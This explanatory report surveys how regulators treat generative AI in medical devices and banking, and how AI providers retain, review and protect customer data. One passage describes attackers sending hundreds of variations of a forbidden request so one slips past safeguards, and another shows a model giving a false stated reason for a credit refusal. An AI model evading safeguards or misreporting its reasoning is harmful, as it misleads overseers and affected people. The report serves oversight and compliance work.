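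Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA paper's examples of different risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the software only supplies information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

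*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers already use to assess the probability and severity of harm. More independence means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions to the patient. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

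In Case B, the order-proposing function would therefore be classed as "action-directing", but its position on the other axis would depend on the drug. The same tool could propose both skin cream and insulin, so its maker would have to either justify its use for drugs like insulin or prevent it from proposing them.

As Covington notes, the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the risk. This criticism is fair, because if "consider raising the dose" and "raise the dose" fell into different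 categories, makers would soon add "consider" just to change a product's category.

The Chamber also objects to presuming that tools for patients are riskier. The FDA is considering this because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. The Chamber says risk depends on whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision, and it contrasts information to discuss at a future visit with advice to change a medicine immediately. The distinction is sound, but it also supports the FDA's case, since a patient at home often has nobody to check advice to change a medicine.

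ATA Action, a lobby group for telehealth companies, argues that the FDA should instead compare a device with the care a patient would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means a six-month wait or no care. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, calls this the "real-world alternative" standard. This is the strongest argument for lighter oversight, because keeping a useful tool off the market also harms people. But a tool approved because it is better than no care could end up replacing a doctor in a city clinic, so the argument works only if the approval limits where and for whom clinics may use the tool.

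### Examining software like a doctor

Nobody can test a medical device on every sentence a patient might say. The FDA suggests borrowing from how doctors are trained and licensed, since they also can't show in advance that they can handle every case. The device would first undergo benchmarks, standard tests away from patients, and then "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the tool's permitted scope, stating uncertainty, calculating doses from weight and kidney function, giving consistent answers to rephrased questions, and working equally well for people with different dialects. For agents, the benchmarks would also test whether the software detects errors returned by other programs and stops for human approval before irreversible actions. The maker would choose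 the elements that fit the product and its risk.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees the output
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgement of its performance on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

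Not every device would need the last. For Case B, a shadow deployment might run for a month, with the tool proposing orders that the treating doctors wouldn't see. Independent doctors would then examine every case where the tool's proposal differed from the treating doctor's order. They would also need to examine a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both could be wrong. This would show how good the proposals were, but not how doctors would behave once they saw them.

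The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and it wants tests of specific tasks. It is right that the analogy with humans is weak, since a doctor who passes a pharmacology exam can be expected to know not to refill a dead patient's prescription, but the same can't be assumed of a model that passes. Still, most of the ten elements are specific, so the dispute may be mainly about the name.

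Lenz points out that device makers normally derive their pass marks from written design requirements, and that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write these for a product whose outputs vary, so the specification is again missing. A benchmark can show that the tool chose the right antibiotic in 970 of 1,000 cases, but someone still has to decide whether 970 is enough and whether the 30 wrong choices were harmless. The paper suggests comparing the tool with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician, which at least gives the maker a standard to write down.

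### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It also argues that monitoring catches failures that no study predicted. Innolitics would gain from the change, but it is right that a study covers only one version, which matters especially when the provider may replace the model within the year.

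The drawback is that patients encounter the failures first. Monitoring also depends on detectable failures, and nobody files a report when a doctor accepts a slightly wrong dose and the patient recovers slowly. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

Industry is also divided over the second half of the bargain, monitoring after sale. In comments reported by Healthcare Dive, apparently responding to an earlier request, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and said that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms". The hospitals' association, the AHA, told the FDA in an earlier letter that existing frameworks don't yet fully account for bias, invented content and drift in AI devices. If the FDA relaxed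 its evidence requirements before sale and also accepted AdvaMed's position, nobody would collect the missing evidence.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asks how to divide the work of monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. A cheaper approval for the vendor could leave a rural clinic's own doctors with a monthly review to do.

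### A component the maker neither built nor controls

In Case B the device maker would usually be the integrator, which rents its model from a provider. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as the clinic uses it, so the integrator can't rely on the provider's general test scores. It has to show that the whole device is safe, including a model whose training data and internal workings it has never seen.

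Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the provider's model may influence what the device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. Each can matter clinically. For example, the integrator's software might read the dose from a field that has always contained a number in milligrams. An updated model that writes "half a tablet" there could break the device, even if the model is better at medicine.

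Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want responsibility to rest with the companies that make the tools, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is convincing when the choice is between a clinic and an integrator. But the integrator can make the same argument about the provider, and "developers" could mean either company.

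As a remedy, the FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for general models on which others build products. The provider would send the FDA confidential information about its model and could permit the integrator to refer to the file in its own application. Innolitics lists the possible contents: the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different patient groups, safeguards, whether audit logs are available, and commitments to announce updates.

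Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The integrator would still have to prove its device safe. The file would let an FDA reviewer see facts that may remain hidden from the integrator and would remain hidden from the clinic.

The FDA's paper acknowledges that providers have limited incentive to disclose. Medical devices are a small part of a large provider's business, and a file that lists health care failures could be used against it in a lawsuit. Innolitics hopes that providers will compete for medical customers by submitting master files. Integrators could encourage this by requiring a master file before they buy, though few are big enough to insist.

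An integrator can also give the model less to do. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product's design as a conversational layer around a deterministic protocol, so that fixed rules govern the clinical decision. In Case B, the model could extract the diagnosis from the conversation and ordinary software could look up the dose. The model might still record the patient's weight incorrectly, but that error is much easier to test for and to show on a screen.

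### Can a change plan cover the provider's update?

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the maker can foresee. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission. The first such plans date from 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them.

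These plans suit a maker that retrains its own model every six months. A provider's update is harder to plan for because the integrator doesn't know what will change or when. The integrator could still write a plan to run the original benchmarks on the complete device when the provider releases a successor to the current model, switch only if the results meet the agreed pass marks, and otherwise keep the old version. Whether the FDA would accept such an open description of the change is unsettled. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate provider updates, and mentions these plans as one option among several.

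The plan would work only if the old version remained available during the tests, because the device would otherwise have no model to use if the new one failed. The integrator therefore needs version pinning, a contract term that fixes the device to one dated version of the model, and enough notice before the provider retires that version.

An unannounced change is worse, because patients are exposed to it before the first test. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release requires new verification. An integrator that doesn't know about the change won't know to do that verification.

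Innolitics proposes running a test every night to catch such changes. This is worth doing, but a small nightly test misses many of them. Suppose an update doubles the device's error rate from 1% to 2%. On 500 fresh cases a night, the expected number of errors would rise from five to ten. An alarm set at ten errors would miss the change on nearly half the nights, and would go off about once a month when nothing had changed. Combining a week of results would make the doubling clear, but the device would be proposing orders at the higher error rate throughout that week.

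### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU device law has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so the part of Case B that proposes orders could be exempt in Ohio but need a certificate in the Netherlands. The status of the note-writing part is less clear. In Medtech Insight's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, one expert said that an EU regulator was unlikely to treat summarisation tools as devices.

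Britain has been stricter about treating AI note-taking tools as medical devices, but looser about how devices are certified. NHS England's 2025 guidance treats a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely to be a medical device. However, under the UK's older device regulations, many software makers can declare their own compliance in the lowest risk class. The government has been planning to move more software into higher classes, so a British hospital should check the current rules before it accepts a vendor's self-declaration.

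The three systems are more alike in how they treat updates. Under the EU AI Act, changes that a maker plans and has assessed at the outset don't later count as substantial modifications. In 2023 the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. Both approaches assume that the maker plans the change.

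## Finding what financial supervision requires

Since 2011, American banks have followed common guidance for checking their models. Regulators rewrote that guidance in April 2026 and left out generative AI and AI agents. A bank that wants to run the Case C agent, which holds or releases suspicious payments, must therefore work out its duties mostly from older, more general law.

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide most of the rest.

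### How a bank checks a model

Bankers used the word "model" long before chatbots, for tools such as formulas that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A bad model can lose a bank a great deal of money before anyone notices, so banks inventory, validate and monitor their models. This practice is called model risk management, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the current version.

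A bank with a formula for predicting mortgage defaults, for example, records it in an inventory, with enough detail for others to understand its risks. Before the bank first uses the formula, experts who are independent enough to be objective validate it. They examine its design, assumptions and choice of data, and look for situations in which it would give misleading results. They also need enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

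The bank then compares predictions with results, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. Suppose the formula predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers, or 2%, will default within a year. If defaults were independent, chance would seldom move the total by more than about 30. If 350 borrowers default, either the formula is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the formula. The bank keeps monitoring the formula for as long as it is in use, because customers, products and markets change.

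### Why a hosted model fits the routine badly

The guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A hosted model that describes a suspicious payment in prose gives the bank no such estimate to compare with an outcome.

Validation also depends on a clear statement of what the model is for, but providers build hosted models to answer almost anything. A bank can instead validate the model for one use. The use in Case C, deciding whether a payment stopped by the fraud filters should go ahead, is narrow enough to state. But the test then covers the bank's instructions, search tools and software as well as the model, and a change to any of them could make the result out of date.

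The bank's validators can't examine the model's design or training data either. Vendors kept their formulas secret long before AI, and the guidance accepts that benchmarking against other models may be more practical than reviewing the theory. According to a comparison by IBM, the 2011 guidance gave more detailed advice on vendor models than the new text does, including other ways to validate a model when the bank has limited access to the code. Banks that rent hosted models need this kind of advice.

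Changing model versions also makes it harder to check a model's decisions against outcomes. A mortgage may take two years to go bad, and by then the provider may have retired the version that assessed the application, leaving the bank with good evidence about a model it no longer uses. Payment fraud is easier to check, since victims often complain within days or weeks. Even there the evidence is lopsided, because the bank hears about fraud it missed but rarely gets confirmation that a payment it held was fraudulent.

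### What changed in April 2026

The 2011 guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It had no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdraws a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

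The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models stay in scope. In Case C, the guidance therefore covers the statistical score that flags a payment but not the agent that reads the score and moves the money.

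The same footnote says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, so a bank is still expected to have them. The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. In July, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) still described the request as planned.

### What still binds a bank

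Banks must operate in a safe and sound manner whatever technology they use. SR 26-2 warns that the agencies may act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. Under an OCC rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, examiners can't criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. If something goes wrong at a bank that ignored non-binding guidance, examiners could therefore still quote that guidance in a letter to the bank.

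The OCC and FDIC narrowed this kind of supervision on 27 August 2026, when they finalised standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) says the standards raise the bar for formal criticism and leave more of the responsibility for managing risk to banks. In Case C, a wrongly held payment can cause a family to lose its house purchase without visibly affecting a large bank's accounts, so protection against that sort of harm depends mainly on consumer law.

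The agencies' joint guidance on third parties, issued in June 2023, covers a supplier relationship from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. It leaves the bank responsible for whatever the supplier does on its behalf. In Case C, the bank would need to examine both the integrator and the provider behind it, whose staff the bank may never meet. This text is also guidance, so it binds a bank only indirectly, through the duty to operate safely and soundly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called it vague in a May 2026 speech, and the Federal Reserve is working to simplify it, so it may soon change.

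The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is binding consumer law. It requires a bank to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorised electronic payment and generally to refund most or all of it. If a thief took over the account and the AI agent released the payment, the bank usually bears the loss. But if a fraudster talked the customer into sending the money, the Act generally gives no refund.

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to watch for money laundering and to report suspicious activity, generally within 30 days of detecting it. It also forbids banks from telling the people involved that a report has been filed. An AI agent could break this rule by revealing a report while explaining a held payment to a customer. The withdrawal of the 2021 statement on models doesn't affect these requirements.

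### Giving reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be the principal ones for the decision and must describe factors the lender actually considered. Stating that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet internal standards isn't enough.

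Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to assess mortgage applications. The model recommends refusing one, and when the bank asks why, the response is that the applicant has been in the job for only a year. The bank could easily paste this specific, polite explanation into a letter, but, as with the drug proposals in Case B, the stated reason may not be the real one.

The bank can test the stated reason by changing one year in the job to ten and running the application again. The result is still a refusal. The bank then restores the original figure, halves the applicant's existing debts and gets an approval. Debt affected this decision and time in the job apparently did not, so the letter would have given a false reason, and the applicant might have stayed in a job for years to fix the wrong problem. If changing the applicant's neighbourhood had reversed the decision, the bank would also have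 a discrimination problem.

These tests get closer to what the law requires than the model's own account does, but they take a lot of work. The bank has to repeat each version many times because answers vary between runs, and it has to test factors together because two may matter only in combination.

Loan officers also invent reasons for decisions they made on instinct, and the law doesn't accept invented reasons from them either. But a bank can give its officers a written lending policy, check their files against it, and ask them what happened.

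A safer design uses an ordinary scorecard to make the decision. The hosted model extracts income and debts from the applicant's documents, the scorecard adds up points, and the bank bases its stated reasons on the items that lost the applicant the most points. UpDoc's medical product similarly separates conversation from fixed rules. The bank still has to check the extraction, because a misread payslip would lead to a wrong decision even if the scorecard's calculation could be explained precisely.

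None of this applies directly to Case C, since holding a payment isn't a refusal of credit.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, under the name "super intelligence". The OCC notes that its guidance on models already covers the older kinds of AI, so the new document is mainly about generative and agentic systems. (The agency prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.)

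The framework groups sixteen components under six "pillars":

- Purpose covers what the system may do. In Case C, that includes whether the agent may release payments as well as hold them.
- Risk covers the consequences if an output or action is wrong.
- Control covers the means of preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions, including human approval, data rules and cyber security.
- Oversight covers who watches the system and who is accountable for its use.
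- Resilience covers how the bank detects and contains a failure, recovers from it, and keeps essential business running in the meantime.
- Assurance covers the evidence that the controls still work, from tests, records, checks on vendors and internal audit.

The most useful idea in the OCC document is that a bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the decision has passed from a person to the software. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is the same graded approach that nuclear regulation uses, and it suits Case C better than the EU AI Act's classification by purpose.

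Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank might weigh, such as whether it can reverse the action, how sensitive the data are and how broad the agent's permissions are. The law firm adds that the bank may repeat the assessment after a material change. A provider's update could well count as a material change.

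The OCC says the framework creates no new expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to assess themselves against it and that examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. A sensible compliance officer will still read the framework, since it shows what examiners may consider.

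### Case C at three levels

The framework also includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The method is only illustrative, so a bank can keep its own scale, and how it ranks the uses matters more than what it calls the tiers. The agent in Case C could work at any of three levels.

| What the agent does | What an error can cause | Can the bank undo it? | Transfer of agency | Likely tier |
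|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report for an investigator | The investigator misses a fraud or files an incomplete report | Usually, if someone notices before acting on the draft | Small | Lowest |
| Holds a payment | A customer misses a deadline | It can release the money, but may not be able to repair the customer's loss | Large, though staff can lift the hold | Middle, or highest for urgent payments |
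| Releases a payment | The money reaches a thief | Often not | Almost complete, because the money may be gone before anyone looks | Highest |

Even the lowest tier can cause harm. A draft that concludes "no suspicion" may lead a busy investigator to close the case, and the bank then releases the payment based on a document that was supposed to have no effect. The doubts about human approval in every sector also apply to how much protection the investigator provides.

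Wrongly held payments are likely to be far more common than wrongly released ones, although holding a payment looks safer. Suppose the filters stop 10,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent, and the agent gets 2% of each kind wrong. It releases 10 fraudulent payments and holds 190 honest ones. Each fraudulent payment released may be irreversible, while most of the 190 customers suffer only a delay. But a few of the held payments may be house deposits or wages, where a delay can do more harm. A bank that counts only stolen money would therefore overrate the agent.

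The tier also depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. If a payment leaves within seconds unless someone stops it, an agent that decides not to hold it is in effect releasing it. Some payments are also released by default if the bank's software lifts every hold after 24 hours. In either case, the bank should classify an agent that only has permission to hold payments as one that can also release them.

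Classifying each permission separately therefore makes more sense than giving the whole product one tier. The bank can then allow drafting on the first day and leave release switched off.

### What examiners ask in practice

Examiners were asking about AI months before the framework appeared. In June 2026, The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. According to Tolomia, relaying the same Reuters reporting, every routine examination by the two agencies now includes some discussion of AI.

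Examiners ask what technical limits apply to a model, how the bank organises human review, and who can step in when a system fails. They also ask about backup plans and "kill switches" for disabling a system in an emergency, whether vendors and their subcontractors meet comparable standards, and whether an AI tool draws on data it isn't authorised to use. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October they were also asking about Chinese-developed technology and the control of increasingly autonomous systems.

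For Case C, a bare "yes" to the question about a kill switch would not be enough, because thousands of payments may be waiting for a decision when staff switch the agent off. The software could then release them all, including any to thieves, or hold them all, which would make honest customers wait until staff have worked through the queue. The bank needs to have chosen between these options beforehand and to have enough staff to review held payments.

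Many banks seem unready for such questions. In the first half of 2026, the compliance company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bankers in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Kill switches got 34% of the answers and reporting AI failures to regulators got 38%. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, uses the sum of these figures but overstates the result, because a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place.

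So far the agencies have used these conversations mainly to gather facts and have not mandated specific practices, though a bank without good answers may still find the conversations uncomfortable.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

Britain has kept its model guidance broader. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, has applied its model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a model that writes text. These banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, which gives at least one executive a personal reason to check what the agent is doing.

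British payment rules also make wrong releases more expensive for banks in Case C. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending domestic payments, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. An American bank could leave many of these losses with the customer. A British bank can also delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, so a hold by the agent needs a basis that the bank can defend.

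The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act is binding law and has applied since January 2025. It treats a hosted model like any other technology service. Banks must keep a register of their contracts for such services, report major incidents and, for important functions, secure the right to audit the provider and exit the contract. The act's rules for critical suppliers address the risk of depending on a few providers.

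EU law on explanations covers more kinds of decision than the American rule on credit. Data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect a person, and wrongly holding a house deposit might qualify. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit assessment, that the person affected is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A generated justification would have the same problem under that ruling as under Regulation B. The EU's rules on instant euro payments, however, push firms towards automated decisions, because the money must arrive within ten seconds and no person can review a payment in that time.

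Singapore has come closest to a dedicated rulebook for banks' AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance resembles the OCC's transfer of agency, though the OCC wrote its framework for examiners rather than banks.

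Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank also want better recovery plans from banks, because both fear that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for AI governance and third-party risk, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*.

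### Useful flexibility or an unfilled gap?

American regulators present the exclusion of generative AI as deliberate. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), Comptroller Jonathan Gould told Congress that the OCC had revised the model guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI. Bowman argued in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) that such a fast-changing technology needs adaptable guidance. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

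They have a point, because under a strict reading of SR 11-7, a bank might have spent months validating an assistant that summarises meetings, even though it produced no outcomes to analyse. Rules written in early 2025 for that year's chatbots would also have been little help with agents that work unattended for hours, which JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy in late 2026.

The American Banker commentary *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework fitted language models poorly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners will still ask questions, and banks now have to guess what a good answer is. Banks had asked for clarification rather than removal. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) complained that supervisors interpreted the model and third-party guidance inconsistently, and it wanted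 them to clarify how the guidance applied to AI. Taking AI out of the model guidance doesn't make examiners more consistent. The November framework helps, but only the OCC has adopted it, so a bank supervised by the FDIC could face different questions about the same agent.

The flexible approach seems right for drafting tools, since their mistakes usually do little harm and a person can catch them. It is much harder to defend for an agent that releases payments. A bank has every reason to be careful when it bears the loss, but when a fraudster tricks an American customer into sending a payment, the customer generally bears it. A short binding rule requiring agents to be tested before they make irreversible payments would fill that part of the gap without covering tools that summarize meetings.

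## Controlling what the provider receives, keeps and discloses

Clinics, banks and nuclear operators hold records that the law restricts them from sharing, and using a hosted model on a record requires sending it to the provider. The main providers promise business customers not to train models on such records without permission. Their promises about how long they keep copies and who may read them are weaker and vary between companies.

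### Following one patient's record

Suppose a patient who takes lithium for bipolar disorder comes to the clinic in Case B with a painful knee. The tool needs to know about the lithium because ibuprofen can raise it to toxic levels, so the integrator's software adds the medicines list and two earlier notes to the prompt. One of those notes also describes the patient's divorce, which has nothing to do with the knee but goes to the provider anyway. (Whether the patient must agree to this is a separate matter.)

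The software found the notes in a retrieval store, an index of copied records that it searches before each request. The integrator's engineers can often read this store for as long as the contract allows. Some integrators rent the store from the model provider instead. OpenAI keeps such a store until the customer deletes it and removes the data from its servers 30 days later.

The text is unencrypted in the memory of the provider's machines while the model processes it. The provider may also cache intermediate results so that the model can skip part of the calculation when a later prompt begins with the same text. The cache holds numbers computed from the patient's words, so the note can't be read directly from it. OpenAI may keep this cache for up to 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Gemini models also cache data for up to 24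 hours by default, and some models store it on disk, but customers can turn caching off.

The safety log matters more because it can contain readable text. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to detect misuse. If ten doctors each see 20 patients a day, a complete log would hold about 4,000 visits at any time.

Some of the provider's staff can read parts of such a log. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, no employee can read retained conversations by default, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the automated safety system flags it, and each access is logged in a tamper-proof record. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, also limits human review to flagged material and potentially abusive patterns.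 Its reviewers need a manager's approval, and those who review material from services deployed in the European Economic Area work in that area.

A doctor's question about lethal doses of lithium could trigger a flag, and the provider would then keep it much longer than an unflagged one. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* limits storage to two years for flagged prompts and answers, and seven years for their safety scores.

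Support staff may see patient data if a clinic employee pastes a faulty note into a support ticket. Under its healthcare arrangement, Anthropic assumes that tickets contain no patient data. OpenAI classes support requests as "system data", which it may store outside the region the customer chose.

Subcontractors and outside services also handle some of the data. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses. If the tool can search the web, part of the prompt may become a search query. Google stores queries from its search feature for up to three days and prompts sent through its maps feature for 30 days. Customers can avoid this storage only by not using those features.

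After a month, the ordinary safety log should no longer contain the visit, but the retrieval store, the support ticket and any flagged copy have their own retention schedules. Anthropic keeps feedback and the associated data for five years, so a doctor who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad answer in one of Anthropic's own products may preserve the conversation for longer than the safety system would have.

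### What the business terms promise

Many regulated customers ask for zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. The table compares the providers' published terms from autumn 2026, except for Microsoft's, which date from May. Google Cloud has separate rules for its most capable models, and the table gives only the rules for its ordinary ones. Microsoft's page does not give a retention period in days, so that figure comes from a company moderator's forum answer (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

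| Provider | Default storage for safety monitoring | Zero data retention | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | By approval; stored files, batch jobs and hosted agents don't qualify | Storage in ten regions, but processing in only some of them |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days; longer if flagged | By agreement; generally unavailable for the most capable models | Depends on the service and its settings |
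| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; customers with a master agreement are exempt | Possible if the customer avoids or disables several features | Logs stay in the customer's chosen region |
| Microsoft | Flagged samples, up to 30 days according to Singh | Approved customers can have storage for human review turned off | Storage in the chosen area; "Global" deployments may process data elsewhere |

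If a British hospital selects the United Kingdom in OpenAI's settings, OpenAI will store its content there but may process it in another country. OpenAI offers processing within the region only for the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. American courts may also be able to reach data stored in Europe, since US law can require an American company to produce data it controls abroad.

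Anthropic's zero data retention also excludes some features. Batch processing, for example, keeps data for 29 days. If an integrator uses an excluded feature, the request still goes through, and Anthropic stores the data under that feature's ordinary rules. Anthropic's separate healthcare setting is safer here because it rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Under either arrangement, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

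If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even under zero data retention, because it must report apparent abuse. A paediatric clinic needs to know this before it uploads photographs of rashes.

Deletion also removes records the deployer may need. If the tool proposes ibuprofen and the patient taking lithium is poisoned, investigators will want the exact prompt, but a provider that deleted it as agreed won't have it. So the clinic or integrator has to keep its own copy, secured like the rest of the medical record.

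### Why providers want to keep the data

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. It has since applied the rule to their successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models and explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Each may look harmless on its own, so a safety system that keeps no record of earlier requests may miss the attack. A system with a month of records can link the requests. It can also detect that someone has started using a hospital's stolen credentials at night to write malware.

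The objection to data retention is that logs then hold thousands of innocent patients' records because of a few attackers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. OpenAI responded in August with an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy.

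Both companies now propose to leave the log with the customer. In OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, software examines related requests in storage that the customer controls. If it finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the activity, and its staff can't read the text, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets the customer hold the log and the encryption keys, and sends flags to the customer's reviewers. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications, so a clinic that buys an integrator's product can't assume it is covered.

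These designs are an improvement for a hospital or bank, whose reviewers already have permission to see the records. They work less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker is then the one best placed to investigate the flag. The provider can still cut off such an account, but it must decide from only a category and a severity score, so it could cut off a toxicology clinic by mistake. The clinic might then have to disclose patient data to win its appeal.

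OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. A deployer should therefore negotiate how much notice it gets, and what it may do if the new terms conflict with its legal duties.

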